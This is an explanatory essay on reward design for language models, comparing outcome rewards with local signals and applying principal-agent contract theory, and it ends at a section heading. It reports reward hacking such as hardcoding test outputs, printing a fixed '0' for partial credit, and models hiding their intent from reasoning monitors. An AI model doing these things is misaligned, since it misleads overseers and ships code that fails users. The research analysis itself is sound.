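# Does splitting a reward into many local signals widen or narrow the room for gaming?

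## Outcome rewards, local signals and what counts as gaming

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, some procedure gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The designer can reward only the finished result, which is called an outcome reward, or split the reward into local signals that score single steps, separate qualities of the work, or partial progress. Both arrangements leave room for gaming, meaning that the system raises its score in ways that do not serve the designer's aim. Researchers disagree about which leaves more. Economists have debated a similar question for decades, because firms also have to choose between paying people for a result and paying them by several measures.

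*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exercise in which a language model must write a program that takes a grid of whole numbers and returns a second grid. Each cell of the second grid holds the remainder, after division by 12345, of the product of all the numbers in the first grid except the one in that position. A test suite runs the program on a list of inputs and compares its outputs with the right ones. The designer wants a program that works on every grid, but the tests cover only some grids and check only outputs, so a program can pass them without being what the designer wanted.

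Training changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup for a language model: the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete response. Usually every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score for the whole response. A program of several hundred tokens therefore gets one number for several hundred decisions. This makes credit assignment, which means deciding how much each action contributed to the reward, a common reason for using local signals, apart from any concern about gaming.

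*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. The model writes several programs for each problem; *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used sixteen attempts per question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward $r$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation: $A = (r - \text{mean})/\text{std}$. A positive $A$ makes that program's tokens more probable in future, and a negative $A$ makes them less probable. If one of four programs passes every test and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, $A$ is 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. If all four fail, every $A$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The division also makes the absolute size of a reward irrelevant within a group: rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 would give the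 best program the same 1.73. A partial reward therefore pushes the policy as hard as a full solution does when no other program in the group earns a reward.

The reward can come from a fixed rule or from another model. An answer checker is a rule or program that tests the final result, and its output is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-AI's checkers compared a mathematical answer with the known one and ran code against predefined tests. A learned grader is a neural network that estimates quality. Some learned graders score the whole response, while step graders, also called process reward models (PRMs), score each step of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that developers train step graders to predict either whether a step is correct in itself or how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer.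 These scores can differ, since a faultless line of code in a hopeless approach should get a high score from the first kind of grader and a low one from the second.

### Three ways of splitting a reward

A designer can split the reward over time. For the grid problem, a step grader might score each stage of the reasoning the model writes before its code. Or the model might submit a program, see it fail and try again, with a score for every submission. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) describes such a set-up, in which the environment answers each program with one failing public test and the reward is the share of hidden tests it passes. Splitting over time changes which tokens get the credit. When GRPO uses an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including those in the sound lines of a failed program. In the step-by-step version in *DeepSeekMath*, each token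 receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a late step is no longer penalised for an early mistake.

A reward can also be split over qualities. A judge model reads the finished program and scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness, speed and readability. A formula then combines the scores into one reward, and the weight of a criterion is how much it counts in that total. Simple versions need no judge. DeepSeek-AI added a format score to the accuracy score with equal weight, and in a later model also rewarded the proportion of words in the target language. The language score made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

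The remaining option is to reward sub-goals. The simplest form replaces "all tests pass" with the pass rate, so a program that passes 21 of 25 tests earns 0.84. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) raises the reward in steps, to 0.2 if the code parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then adds the last 0.4 in proportion to the tests passed. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) rewards milestones such as loading the data, and detects them by searching the program's output for an expected line.

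Results for one kind of split may not hold for another, because the signals go wrong for different reasons. A step grader's score is a neural network's estimate, and training can drift towards text that the network overrates. In a rubric, a high mark for polish can offset a low one for substance, and the list may omit something that matters. A program computes the pass rate, so persuasive writing can't raise it, but the pass rate can still rank attempts in the wrong order. On the grid problem, Li and colleagues show one program that relies on dividing very large integers and passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another is closer to a correct solution but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. Suppose a group of four attempts has pass rates of 0.84, 0.50, 0.30 and 0, with the nearly correct program at 0.30. GRPO then gives the slow program an advantage of 1.41 and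 the nearly correct one −0.36, which trains the model away from the better idea.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists systems that add step scores to a reward still based on the final tests, so designers often choose between an outcome reward alone and an outcome reward with local signals added. A step grader and an answer checker also differ both in how finely the reward is divided and in whether a neural network or a fixed program awards it. If the step grader is gamed more, the finer division may not be the cause.

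### Gaming, and four meanings of "room"

Terms vary in this literature. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as two names for exploiting flaws or shortcuts in a reward against the designer's intention. Yang and colleagues retell the standard example of a boat-racing agent that earned points for collecting items and circled a small area collecting the same ones repeatedly, without finishing the race. For the grid problem, the clearest case is a program that stores the expected outputs and computes nothing. The model need not intend any of this, since training reinforces whatever scored above average. The slow program that passes 84% of tests is a less clear case. It is a real attempt, though Li and colleagues count brute-force methods among the shortcuts that a pass-rate reward can reinforce.

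"Room for gaming" can mean four things, and arguments about splitting often slide between them.

"Room for gaming" can mean the exploits that exist, whether or not any system uses them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This definition of hacking is narrower than everyday usage, which also counts behaviour that raises the score and leaves the true reward unchanged. The paper proves that when any policy is allowed, including ones that choose at random, a pair of rewards meets the unhackability condition only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. So practically every reward has exploits in principle, whether or not it is split, though one arrangement may have more than the other.

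Training finds only some of the exploits that a reward allows. An algorithm like GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries, so an exploit that no attempt hits on does no harm. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues for studying the training dynamics of gaming, meaning when and why an exploit emerges, as well as flaws in how the reward was specified. A run in *Agnostics* (2025) shows how quickly a model can find an easy exploit. The researchers gave 1 for a program that passed all tests and 0.2 for one that ran to the end but printed a wrong answer. The average reward from 0.2 scores rose faster than the reward from full solutions, and some programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed "0".

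The loss per exploit, meaning the damage to the designer's aim, also matters. A program that prints "0" is worthless, but nobody would mistake it for a product. The harm is in what the model failed to learn, and the models in that run solved fewer problems than the comparison model. A program that passes every test with memorised outputs could go straight into use and fail there.

The last meaning is how hard the gaming is to notice. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark of programming problems with deliberate openings for cheating. It checks for cheating with held-out tests, judge models, a detector for edits to the test files, and human review. The paper reports that some of the automated methods are better for limiting the errors that gaming causes, and others for finding every instance. In the reward record, a memorised solution looks the same as an honest one because both earn 1, whereas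 the "0" programs showed up at once as a gap between two curves.

A single change can move these quantities in opposite directions. In the grid problem with an all-tests reward, adding 0.2 for any program that runs creates at least one more exploit, which training will probably find early. But this exploit is easy to notice, especially when the 0.2 rewards are recorded separately. If the designer instead adds a monitor that penalises any reasoning in which the model plans to copy the expected outputs, fewer openly declared exploits survive. Yet in experiments by Baker and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise, heavy penalties on undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text, so the remaining exploits were harder to notice. A researcher who counts only detected cases would record the monitor as an improvement.

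### Four positions

Supporters of process supervision, which means training on judgements of how the work proceeds, argue that local signals narrow the room for gaming. In their view, any outcome measure tracks what seems good, which is not quite what is good, and a capable enough system under pressure to raise the measure will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. If people instead understand each step and reward it because it is the right step to take, there is no outcome measure to corrupt. Yang and colleagues make the milder claim that rewarding results alone can leave a model right for the wrong reasons, while step scores can keep its reasoning in line with the final aim. Someone reading the model's steps on the grid problem would see it copying expected outputs into its program, which the test suite would not detect.

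Others hold that local signals widen the room for gaming, because each is one more imperfect target. DeepSeek-AI dropped step graders for three reasons, one of which was that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking". For reasoning tasks, the company also avoided learned graders of whole answers, on similar grounds. Yang and colleagues, who present both sides, describe each added component as a new surface for the policy to exploit, and consider sparse rewards harder to game because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. On this view, adding a style judge and a bonus for running code to the all-tests reward increases the number of weak points from one, the test suite, to three.

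Theorists of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to speed up learning, reply that the additions can leave the best policy unchanged. The extra reward must equal the change in some fixed function of the state, so that the agent gains points for progress and loses them for going back. The boat that circled for items would have gained nothing from such a bonus, because the bonus sums to zero over a full loop. This method does not fix flaws in the original reward.

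Contract theorists, the economists who study how pay affects work, say the answer depends on how much weight each measure carries and how easily a worker can raise it without doing the job. A measure that is easy to fake may do little harm at a low weight, and a large payment can corrupt a fairly good one. The milestone rewards in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* are very easy to fake, because printing one line is enough. But a program that fails starts from −10 and gains only 0.1 per milestone, whereas one that runs without error generally scores between −1 and 1. A failed program that fakes every milestone therefore still scores far below any that works. If every program in the group crashed, though, only the milestones would separate their scores, and GRPO's rescaling would magnify those small differences into a full-strength training signal.

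## What contract theory says about one measure and several

The contract theorists' answer comes from a model with two people, a principal who wants work done and an agent who does it. The principal cannot see what the agent does and cannot write an enforceable contract on the full value of the work, so pay has to depend on a performance measure, a recorded quantity such as units sold or pupils' test scores. The performance measure corresponds to the reward signal in reinforcement learning, though a trained model differs from an employee in ways that affect some of the results.

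### One measure

In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) solves a version with two kinds of action, and the same steps work for any number. The agent chooses how much of each action to take, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Each unit of action $i$ is worth $f_i$ to the principal, so the work is worth $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + \dots + f_na_n$. Each unit also raises the measure by $g_i$, so the measure equals $g \cdot a$ plus random noise, which can be ignored as long as the agent doesn't mind risk. The agent receives a salary plus $b$ times the measure, and bears a cost of $\tfrac12|a|^2 = \tfrac12(a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2)$, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the last.

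One more unit of action $i$ earns the agent $bg_i$ and costs $a_i$. The agent stops where the two are equal, at $a_i = bg_i$, or $a = bg$ for the whole list. The rate $b$ determines how hard the agent works. How the work divides between the actions depends only on $g$, not on the principal's values $f$.

Pay only moves money from one person to the other, so it cancels out of their joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus its cost:

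$$f\cdot a - \tfrac12|a|^2 \;=\; b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2.$$

The surplus is largest at $b = (f\cdot g)/|g|^2$, which equals $(|f|/|g|)\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. The surplus at that rate is $\tfrac12|f|^2\cos^2\theta$.

A principal who could dictate the actions would choose $a = f$ and get $\tfrac12|f|^2$. The squared cosine is therefore the share of the attainable surplus that a measure can deliver when the principal pays on it at the best rate. George Baker proposed using the cosine to evaluate performance measures in papers from 2000 and 2002, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares it to get this share. A measure is congruent if $g$ points in the same direction as $f$. Economists call a lack of congruence distortion.

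Two of Gibbons's examples have the same squared cosine, 0.5, for opposite reasons. In one, both actions are valuable but the measure records only the first, so the agent neglects the second. In the other, only the first action is valuable but the measure records both. The best rate in that case is a half, and the agent does half a unit of each action, which produces 0.5 of value at a cost of 0.25. The principal gets a surplus of 0.25, but could have had 0.5 by dictating the work. The second action is gaming, because it raises the measure and adds nothing to the aim. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie called this window dressing in their 1994 paper on the model, *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations*. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) retells a much-repeated case in which AT&T paid software engineers by the number of lines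 they wrote and got programs with more lines than they needed.

The length of $g$ does not affect the surplus. If every action moves the measure ten times as much, the principal cuts the rate to a tenth and the agent behaves as before. The formula also holds, with adjustments, under some other assumptions. Thiele studies an agent who cannot be made to pay money back, so the principal must leave the agent some of the gains. The best bonus and the principal's profit are then half of what they would otherwise be, but the profit still rises and falls with the squared cosine. If the agent dislikes risk, noise in the measure makes strong incentives expensive, and the best rate falls to $(f\cdot g)/(|g|^2 + r\sigma^2)$, where $r$ is the agent's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

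Congruence differs from correlation because it depends on which actions paying on a measure would induce. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet paying managers on earnings would still lead them to neglect the long run. For the same reason, a measure can look good until someone's pay depends on it. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, recount Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores are informative while nobody has a reason to teach to the test, and would become less so if pay depended on them. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that leaving the scores out of the pay formula does not completely remove the incentive to teach to the test, because a teacher with good scores may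 still get a raise or a better class later.

Baker had reached a similar result by another route in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the agent learns something about the circumstances before acting that the principal doesn't. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new part, but the garage owner sees only that the mechanic sold one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that this fits the many-action model if we treat the same action in different circumstances as different actions. Selling a needed part and selling an unneeded part then have separate entries in $f$ and $g$. Both sales raise the measure equally, so the principal weakens the incentive.

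### When part of the job has no measure

The costs of the actions in Gibbons's version are separate, so paying for one action never makes another harder. Gibbons flags this as a real restriction, because in many jobs the actions compete for the agent's time. In those jobs, paying for what can be measured leaves the rest unrewarded and also draws effort away from it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects these unmeasured qualities. Up to some level, the contractor is willing to work without a bonus. The contractor's effort depends only on the total attention given to the job, so under a fixed wage the contractor doesn't mind how that attention is divided and will follow the client's wishes. With any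 bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor earns more by spending a minute on punctuality than on the unmeasured qualities, so the contractor neglects them and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality fails too, because the contractor then gives punctuality no attention. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the client can measure punctuality well.

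That result leans on two strong assumptions, namely that attention moves between the tasks with no friction and that the neglected side is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. Suppose a teacher covers basic skills, which a test measures perfectly, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. If the teacher would do some of both without a bonus, the best rate for basic skills is

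$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more of each kind of teaching, $C_{12}$ is how much more costly the unmeasured kind becomes as the teacher does more of the measured kind, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly it becomes costly on its own account. With $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal to 1, the best rate is 1 if the two kinds of teaching do not interact, 0.5 if $C_{12}$ is 0.5, and 1.5 if $C_{12}$ is −0.5, meaning that teaching one makes it easier to teach the other. The rate can even be negative for a task that the school values. So the case for weak incentives depends on whether the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete.

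Employers can also use instruments other than pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer can do better by putting the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the others in a second job with weak ones. The employer can also forbid an activity instead of paying enough to draw workers away from it, and a ban is often easier than monitoring how much of the activity goes on. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau (2026) adds that a firm can hire a manager who already cares too much about the badly measured side, and then pay strongly for the well-measured side without causing the manager to neglect the other.

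### Several measures and the best weights

Now let pay depend on several measures, each with its own list $g_j$ and its own weight $b_j$. The agent's reasoning is unchanged, so the actions are $a = b_1g_1 + b_2g_2 + \dots$. By varying the weights, the principal can bring about any combination of the lists, a set that mathematicians call their span, and nothing outside it. The surplus can be rewritten as

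$$f\cdot a - \tfrac12|a|^2 \;=\; \tfrac12|f|^2 - \tfrac12|f-a|^2,$$

so the best the principal can do is to bring $a$ as close to $f$ as the span allows. The closest point is the projection of $f$ onto the span, the foot of the perpendicular from $f$. Calling it $Pf$, the surplus is $\tfrac12|Pf|^2$. With one measure the span is a line and the formula reduces to the squared cosine. The weights that produce the projection are $(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top f$, where the columns of $G$ are the measures' lists, a formula that Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, takes from Feltham and Xie.

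If the principal chooses the best weights, an added measure can't reduce the surplus. Either it enlarges the span, which can only bring the nearest point closer to $f$, or it adds nothing and the principal can ignore it. Once there are as many independent measures as actions, the span contains every possible $a$, including $f$, and distortion disappears. Thiele states in the 2007 paper that, in general, a sufficient number of suitable measures lets the principal induce undistorted effort.

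Extra measures can remove distortion in ways that a designer of local rewards may not have in mind, so this does not settle the question in favour of splitting. In one of Gibbons's examples, only the first of two actions is valuable, but the measure records both. If the principal adds a second measure that records only the useless action, the best weights are 1 on the original measure and −1 on the new one, and the agent then does exactly the right work. The second measure helps because it detects the gaming action, which the principal then penalises. A second measure of the valuable action that could be faked in a new way would help less.

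Budde gives an exact condition for achieving the best possible surplus with a balanced scorecard, a management tool that tracks a firm on financial measures and on others such as customer satisfaction. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if no change in the agent's actions can move one measure without also changing another measure or the principal's objective. If a scorecard is balanced and none of its measures can be derived from the others, some choice of weights achieves the best possible surplus, and every measure gets a nonzero weight. Each measure that the principal can write into the contract then brings pay closer to the objective. If one is left out, for instance because a court could not verify a customer survey, a formula alone cannot achieve the best surplus.

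Balance rules out any fake that changes only one measure. If a worker can raise customer survey scores without serving customers better or changing any other number, the scorecard is unbalanced, and no choice of weights removes the problem. Budde's theorem therefore shows only that many measures are safe from gaming if every possible fake also changes another measure and the weights take that change into account.

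Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the balanced scorecard, distrusted formulas for another reason. A weighted sum can pay a lot to someone who overachieves on a few objectives and neglects the rest, so they suggested paying only when every critical measure clears a threshold, as an all-tests-pass reward does. Budde finds no support for this worry in the linear model, where such mismatches arise only by chance if the scorecard is balanced and the weights are right. Gibbons notes that an agent who has cleared a threshold has no reason to keep working, and more generally that pay with kinks in it changes the agent's incentives from day to day, depending on results so far. Earlier, Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which the efficient contract is linear in the final total and does not depend on intermediate results, even though the agent can watch those results and adjust.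 Splitting the total into daily amounts and paying the same rate for each would give the same contract.

The claim that an added measure can't hurt depends on the weights being right, and to compute them the principal has to know $f$ and every $g_j$, including how each measure responds to tricks nobody has tried yet. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, finds that the best way to combine measures also changes with the agent's ability at each task, so weights that suit one agent may not suit another. Because measures are noisy, the combination that removes distortion is optimal only if it also gives the most precise evaluation of the agent, according to Thiele (2009) in *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, drop some of the usual simplifications and find that optimal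 schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes can upset them.

### A job with a fake for every measure

The following hypothetical example does not come from any of the papers. It uses the projection rule to compare an outcome measure with local measures when each can be gamed.

A job has $n$ parts, and a unit of work on any part is worth 1. The outcome measure rises by 1 for each unit of work on any part and by $m$ for each unit of one fake action, which is worth nothing. Each part also has a local measure, which rises by 1 for each unit of work on that part and by $k$ for each unit of a fake action specific to that measure. Every action, real or fake, has the same cost function as before.

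Suppose the principal pays at a rate $b$, either on the outcome measure or on all the local measures. Both arrangements induce $b$ units of real work on every part, so the better one is the one that induces less costly faking. Paying on the outcome brings about $bm$ units of one fake, at a cost of $\tfrac12b^2m^2$. Paying on the local measures brings about $bk$ units of each of $n$ fakes, at a total cost of $\tfrac12b^2nk^2$. The local measures win if $nk^2 < m^2$, that is, if

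$$k < \frac{m}{\sqrt n}.$$

The condition is stricter if a single trick works on all the local measures at once, as a persuasive writing style might fool a judge on every criterion. The rewards for that trick add up, so the agent does $bnk$ units of it, at a cost of $\tfrac12b^2n^2k^2$. Local measures are then better only if $k < m/n$. With four parts, each local measure has to be less than half as easy to fake as the outcome when the fakes are separate, and less than a quarter as easy when one trick works on all of them. With a hundred parts, the fractions are a tenth and a hundredth.

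How poorly local signals do in those fractions depends on $m$, which compares the outcome fake with work on a single part. If one unit of the outcome fake raises the measure as much as a unit of work on every part together, as when a program stores the expected outputs of a test suite, then $m = n$. The thresholds become $k < \sqrt n$ for separate fakes and $k < 1$ for a shared one. If each local measure has a separate fake that is as effective as honest work on its part ($k = 1$), the local measures deliver half of the attainable surplus, whatever the number of parts, and the outcome measure delivers $1/(n+1)$ of it. If one trick fools every local measure with $k = 1$, the two arrangements tie. Supporters and critics of process supervision could therefore both be right about different tasks, depending largely on whether one trick can fake the whole result and whether one trick can fake every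 step.

An example with two parts, separate fakes and $m = k = 1$ has five actions, in order: work on part one, work on part two, the outcome fake and the two local fakes. Their values are $f = (1,1,0,0,0)$, so $|f|^2 = 2$ and the attainable surplus is 1. The outcome measure has $g = (1,1,1,0,0)$, which gives $f\cdot g = 2$, $|g|^2 = 3$ and a squared cosine of $4/(2\times3) = 0.667$. Equal weights are best for the two local measures because the parts are alike. Their sum is $(1,1,0,1,1)$, with a squared cosine of $4/(2\times4) = 0.5$.

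Now let the principal use all three measures, with weight $w$ on the outcome and $v$ on each local measure. The agent does $w+v$ units of work on each part, $w$ units of the outcome fake and $v$ units of each local fake. The surplus is

$$2(w+v) - \tfrac12\left[2(w+v)^2 + w^2 + 2v^2\right].$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $v$ to zero gives $2 - 2(w+v) = w$ and $2 - 2(w+v) = 2v$. Hence $w = 2v$, so $w = 0.5$, $v = 0.25$ and the surplus is 0.75.

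The last case gives each local measure five times the weight of the outcome. The combined measure is $(6,6,1,5,5)$, with $f\cdot g = 12$ and $|g|^2 = 123$, so the squared cosine is $144/(2\times123) = 0.585$. Every row of the table below assumes the principal chooses the best overall level of pay. The attainable surplus is 1, so the last column also equals the squared cosine.

| Pay depends on | Outcome weight | Weight of each local measure | Work on each part | Outcome fake | Each local fake | Surplus |
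|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Local measures alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best mix | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Local weighted five times the outcome | 0.098 | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.098 | 0.488 | 0.585 |

Adding local measures to the outcome measure, at the best weights, widens the room for gaming in one of its four meanings (the agent uses three exploits instead of one) and narrows it in another (less is lost to exploits). Each extra unit of a fake is harder for the agent to produce than the one before, so spreading the pay over measures with different fakes makes faking less attractive relative to work, which raises every measure it affects.

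For any $n$, $m$ and $k$ with separate fakes, the ratio of surplus obtained to surplus lost is $n/m^2$ for the outcome alone, $1/k^2$ for the local measures alone, and the sum of the two for the best mix. In the example these ratios are 2, 1 and 3, giving surpluses of 0.667, 0.5 and 0.75. The best mix in this model therefore gives the local measures some weight, however easy they are to fake. But that weight can be tiny. The outcome should have $nk^2/m^2$ times the weight of each local measure, so doubling $k$ from 1 to 2 in the example raises that ratio from 2 to 8.

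The local measures can be weighted well above their ideal share before they do harm. In the two-part example, giving every measure the same weight yields a surplus of 0.727, nearly as good as the best mix. The benefit disappears when each local measure has twice the weight of the outcome, and beyond that the principal would do better to drop the local measures. This assumes that the principal also adjusts the overall level of pay. If the principal instead keeps the outcome weight at 0.667, which was right for the outcome alone, and adds local measures at 0.333 each, the ratio is the ideal two to one but total pay is too high. The agent works harder on both parts but also fakes more, and the surplus is 0.667, the same as without the local measures.

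The principal loses more by not knowing about the fakes. Suppose the principal knows about the outcome fake but believes that nobody can fake the local measures. The principal then ignores the outcome and puts a weight of 1 on each local measure, expecting a surplus of 1. The agent does one unit of work on each part and one unit of each local fake, which produces 2 units of value at a cost of 2 and leaves no surplus. A principal who relied on the outcome measure and overlooked its single fake would also set a weight of 1, but would still get a surplus of 0.5. An added measure "cannot hurt" a principal who knows how people will game it, but a principal who adds one because it looks impossible to game takes a larger risk.

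### Fakes that are cheaper than the work

The results so far assume that a unit of faking costs as much as a unit of work, but much of the appeal of a fake is that it is easier. Budde's 2006 paper generalises the squared cosine to costs that differ between actions, by comparing the actions that the measure induces with the best actions instead of comparing the lists $g$ and $f$ directly. For a fake that costs $c$ times as much as the same amount of real work, this means dividing the fake's strength by $\sqrt c$, so a fake at a quarter of the cost counts as twice as strong. If the local fakes in the two-part example cost a quarter as much as real work and the outcome fake costs the same as real work, the local measures alone deliver 0.2 of the attainable surplus instead of 0.5. The best mix drops to 0.692, only slightly above the outcome alone, and gives the outcome eight times the weight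 of each local measure.

In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, Schnedler (2006) concludes, more radically, that the best measure need not be congruent when costs are unequal. Schnedler compares measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, $\rho = |g|^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The congruent measure is the best of these when all tasks are equally difficult, but otherwise another measure does better, and its direction can be almost at right angles to the principal's values. The result requires both noise and a risk-averse agent. If either is missing, a congruent measure achieves the best surplus however difficult the tasks are.

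If the tasks do not affect each other's costs, maximising Schnedler's surplus formula gives a measure whose response to task $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{f_i}{1 + 2rc_i/\rho},$$

where the task costs $c_ia_i^2$ and $r$ is again the agent's aversion to risk. The best measure responds less to difficult tasks than their value would suggest, because rewarding them exposes the agent to risk and buys little effort. Take two tasks of equal value with $2r/\rho = 1$, and let $c$ be 0.5 for the easy task and 5 for the hard one. The best measure then responds four times as strongly to the easy task.

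The best measure favours whatever is easy, but the formula gives a fake a response of zero however easy it is, because a fake has $f_i = 0$. That can change when one action makes another easier or harder. In an example of Budde's, the second of two actions has no value in itself but makes the first one easier. One measure tracks the value exactly and the other responds equally to both actions, with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The exact measure is better for an agent who tolerates risk, and the distorted one is better once $r$ exceeds 2. The second action would count as window dressing if one looked only at $f$ and $g$, yet even a principal who could dictate everything would want some of it, just as a programmer's private notes might be worthless to the customer but still help with the program.

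Most fakes give no such help, and when they are easy, the measure performs worse than its angle suggests. Suppose a measure responds fully to both parts of a two-part job and half as strongly to a fake. Its squared cosine is 0.889, which looks close to congruent. If faking takes a twenty-fifth as much effort as real work, the fake's corrected strength is 2.5 and the measure yields 0.242 of the attainable surplus. A measure that nobody can fake yields 0.5, even if it ignores the second part of the job.

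## How far contract theory carries over to trained models

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws a detailed parallel between contracts and rewards, in which the designer is the principal, the model is the agent and the reward function is the contract. The agent's actions correspond to the behaviours that training can reinforce, such as fixing a bug or storing the expected outputs of a test. The agent's cost of effort is the hardest part to translate, because a model doesn't tire and a dishonest program may be no harder to write than an honest one. The closest counterparts are limits on the length of a response and on how far a training run can change the model, plus the difficulty of discovering a behaviour.

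The conflict of interest also has a different origin. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that employees have desires of their own, whereas a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the conflict returns once the written reward differs from the designer's aim. The system then does well by its reward even where that leaves the designer worse off, and the contract models require no other kind of conflict.

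### Wages, weights and risk

An employer has to compensate the worker for effort, so excessive pay is expensive even when it produces good work. A designer who trains a model gives up nothing by handing out more reward. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), the overseer's objective includes only the behaviour that rewards induce, not the rewards themselves. If the model has a fixed budget, so that the sum of its squared actions can't exceed some limit, the value of its work is proportional to $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between measure and aim, as before. The ranking of reward schemes therefore stays the same. In the two-part job with a fake for every measure, the best mix delivers 87% of the best possible value, the outcome alone 82% and the local measures alone 71%. However, setting rewards too high overall is no longer a danger. The principal who overlooked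 the local fakes lost the whole surplus, but a designer who made the same mistake would still get the 71%.

Weak incentives have no direct counterpart either, at least under GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group. A designer therefore can't soften incentives, as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise, by shrinking every reward. The nearest substitutes are stopping training early or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point.

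The relative weights still matter, but training may not apply the weights written in the formula. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that when the signals are summed before GRPO rescales them, components that vary a lot between attempts can dominate the others. For example, a pass/fail signal that half of all attempts satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 1% satisfy has a standard deviation of 0.1. If both have the same weight in the formula, the easier signal moves the total five times as much. This ratio changes as the model improves, so even a designer who knew the ideal weights would have to keep adjusting the formula during training.

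In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose rescaling each signal separately before adding them up. They found that even then, the model could favor a much easier objective despite its lower weight. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, which resembles the scheme that Kaplan and Norton preferred to a weighted sum.

Attitudes to risk make a larger difference to the theory. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the learner is indifferent to how much the reward varies. This removes the economists' reason for lowering the pay rate on a noisy measure, and also Schnedler's case for measures that are not congruent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that "selling the project" to a risk-neutral agent with enough money gives it perfect incentives, because the agent pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns. The equivalent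 for a model is a reward equal to the designer's full aim, with no lump sum needed. If an outcome reward captured that whole aim, risk would be no reason to add local signals. Noise would still slow learning, because the algorithm would need more attempts to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour.

Thiele's limit on making agents pay money back also disappears, since a designer can make a reward as negative as they like. But a similar limit can arise when a run ends before the harm does. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an assistant whose run ends when a dissatisfied user walks away. A disruptive answer may keep harming the user after that point, but the assistant's reward has stopped. More scores during the conversation would not help unless they accounted for the later harm.

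Finally, contract theory usually takes the agent's tastes as given. In Chaigneau and Sahuguet's *Misaligned Agents*, a manager hired for a bias towards the badly measured side of the job keeps that bias while responding to pay. A designer could imitate this by first training a model to care about readable code and then rewarding it for passing tests. But the second stage changes the same network and may gradually weaken the model's concern for readability. Making models more like employees may not be a good idea either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents that respond to traditional human incentives, such as financial interests of their own, might make the alignment problem worse.

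### Exploits that training has to find

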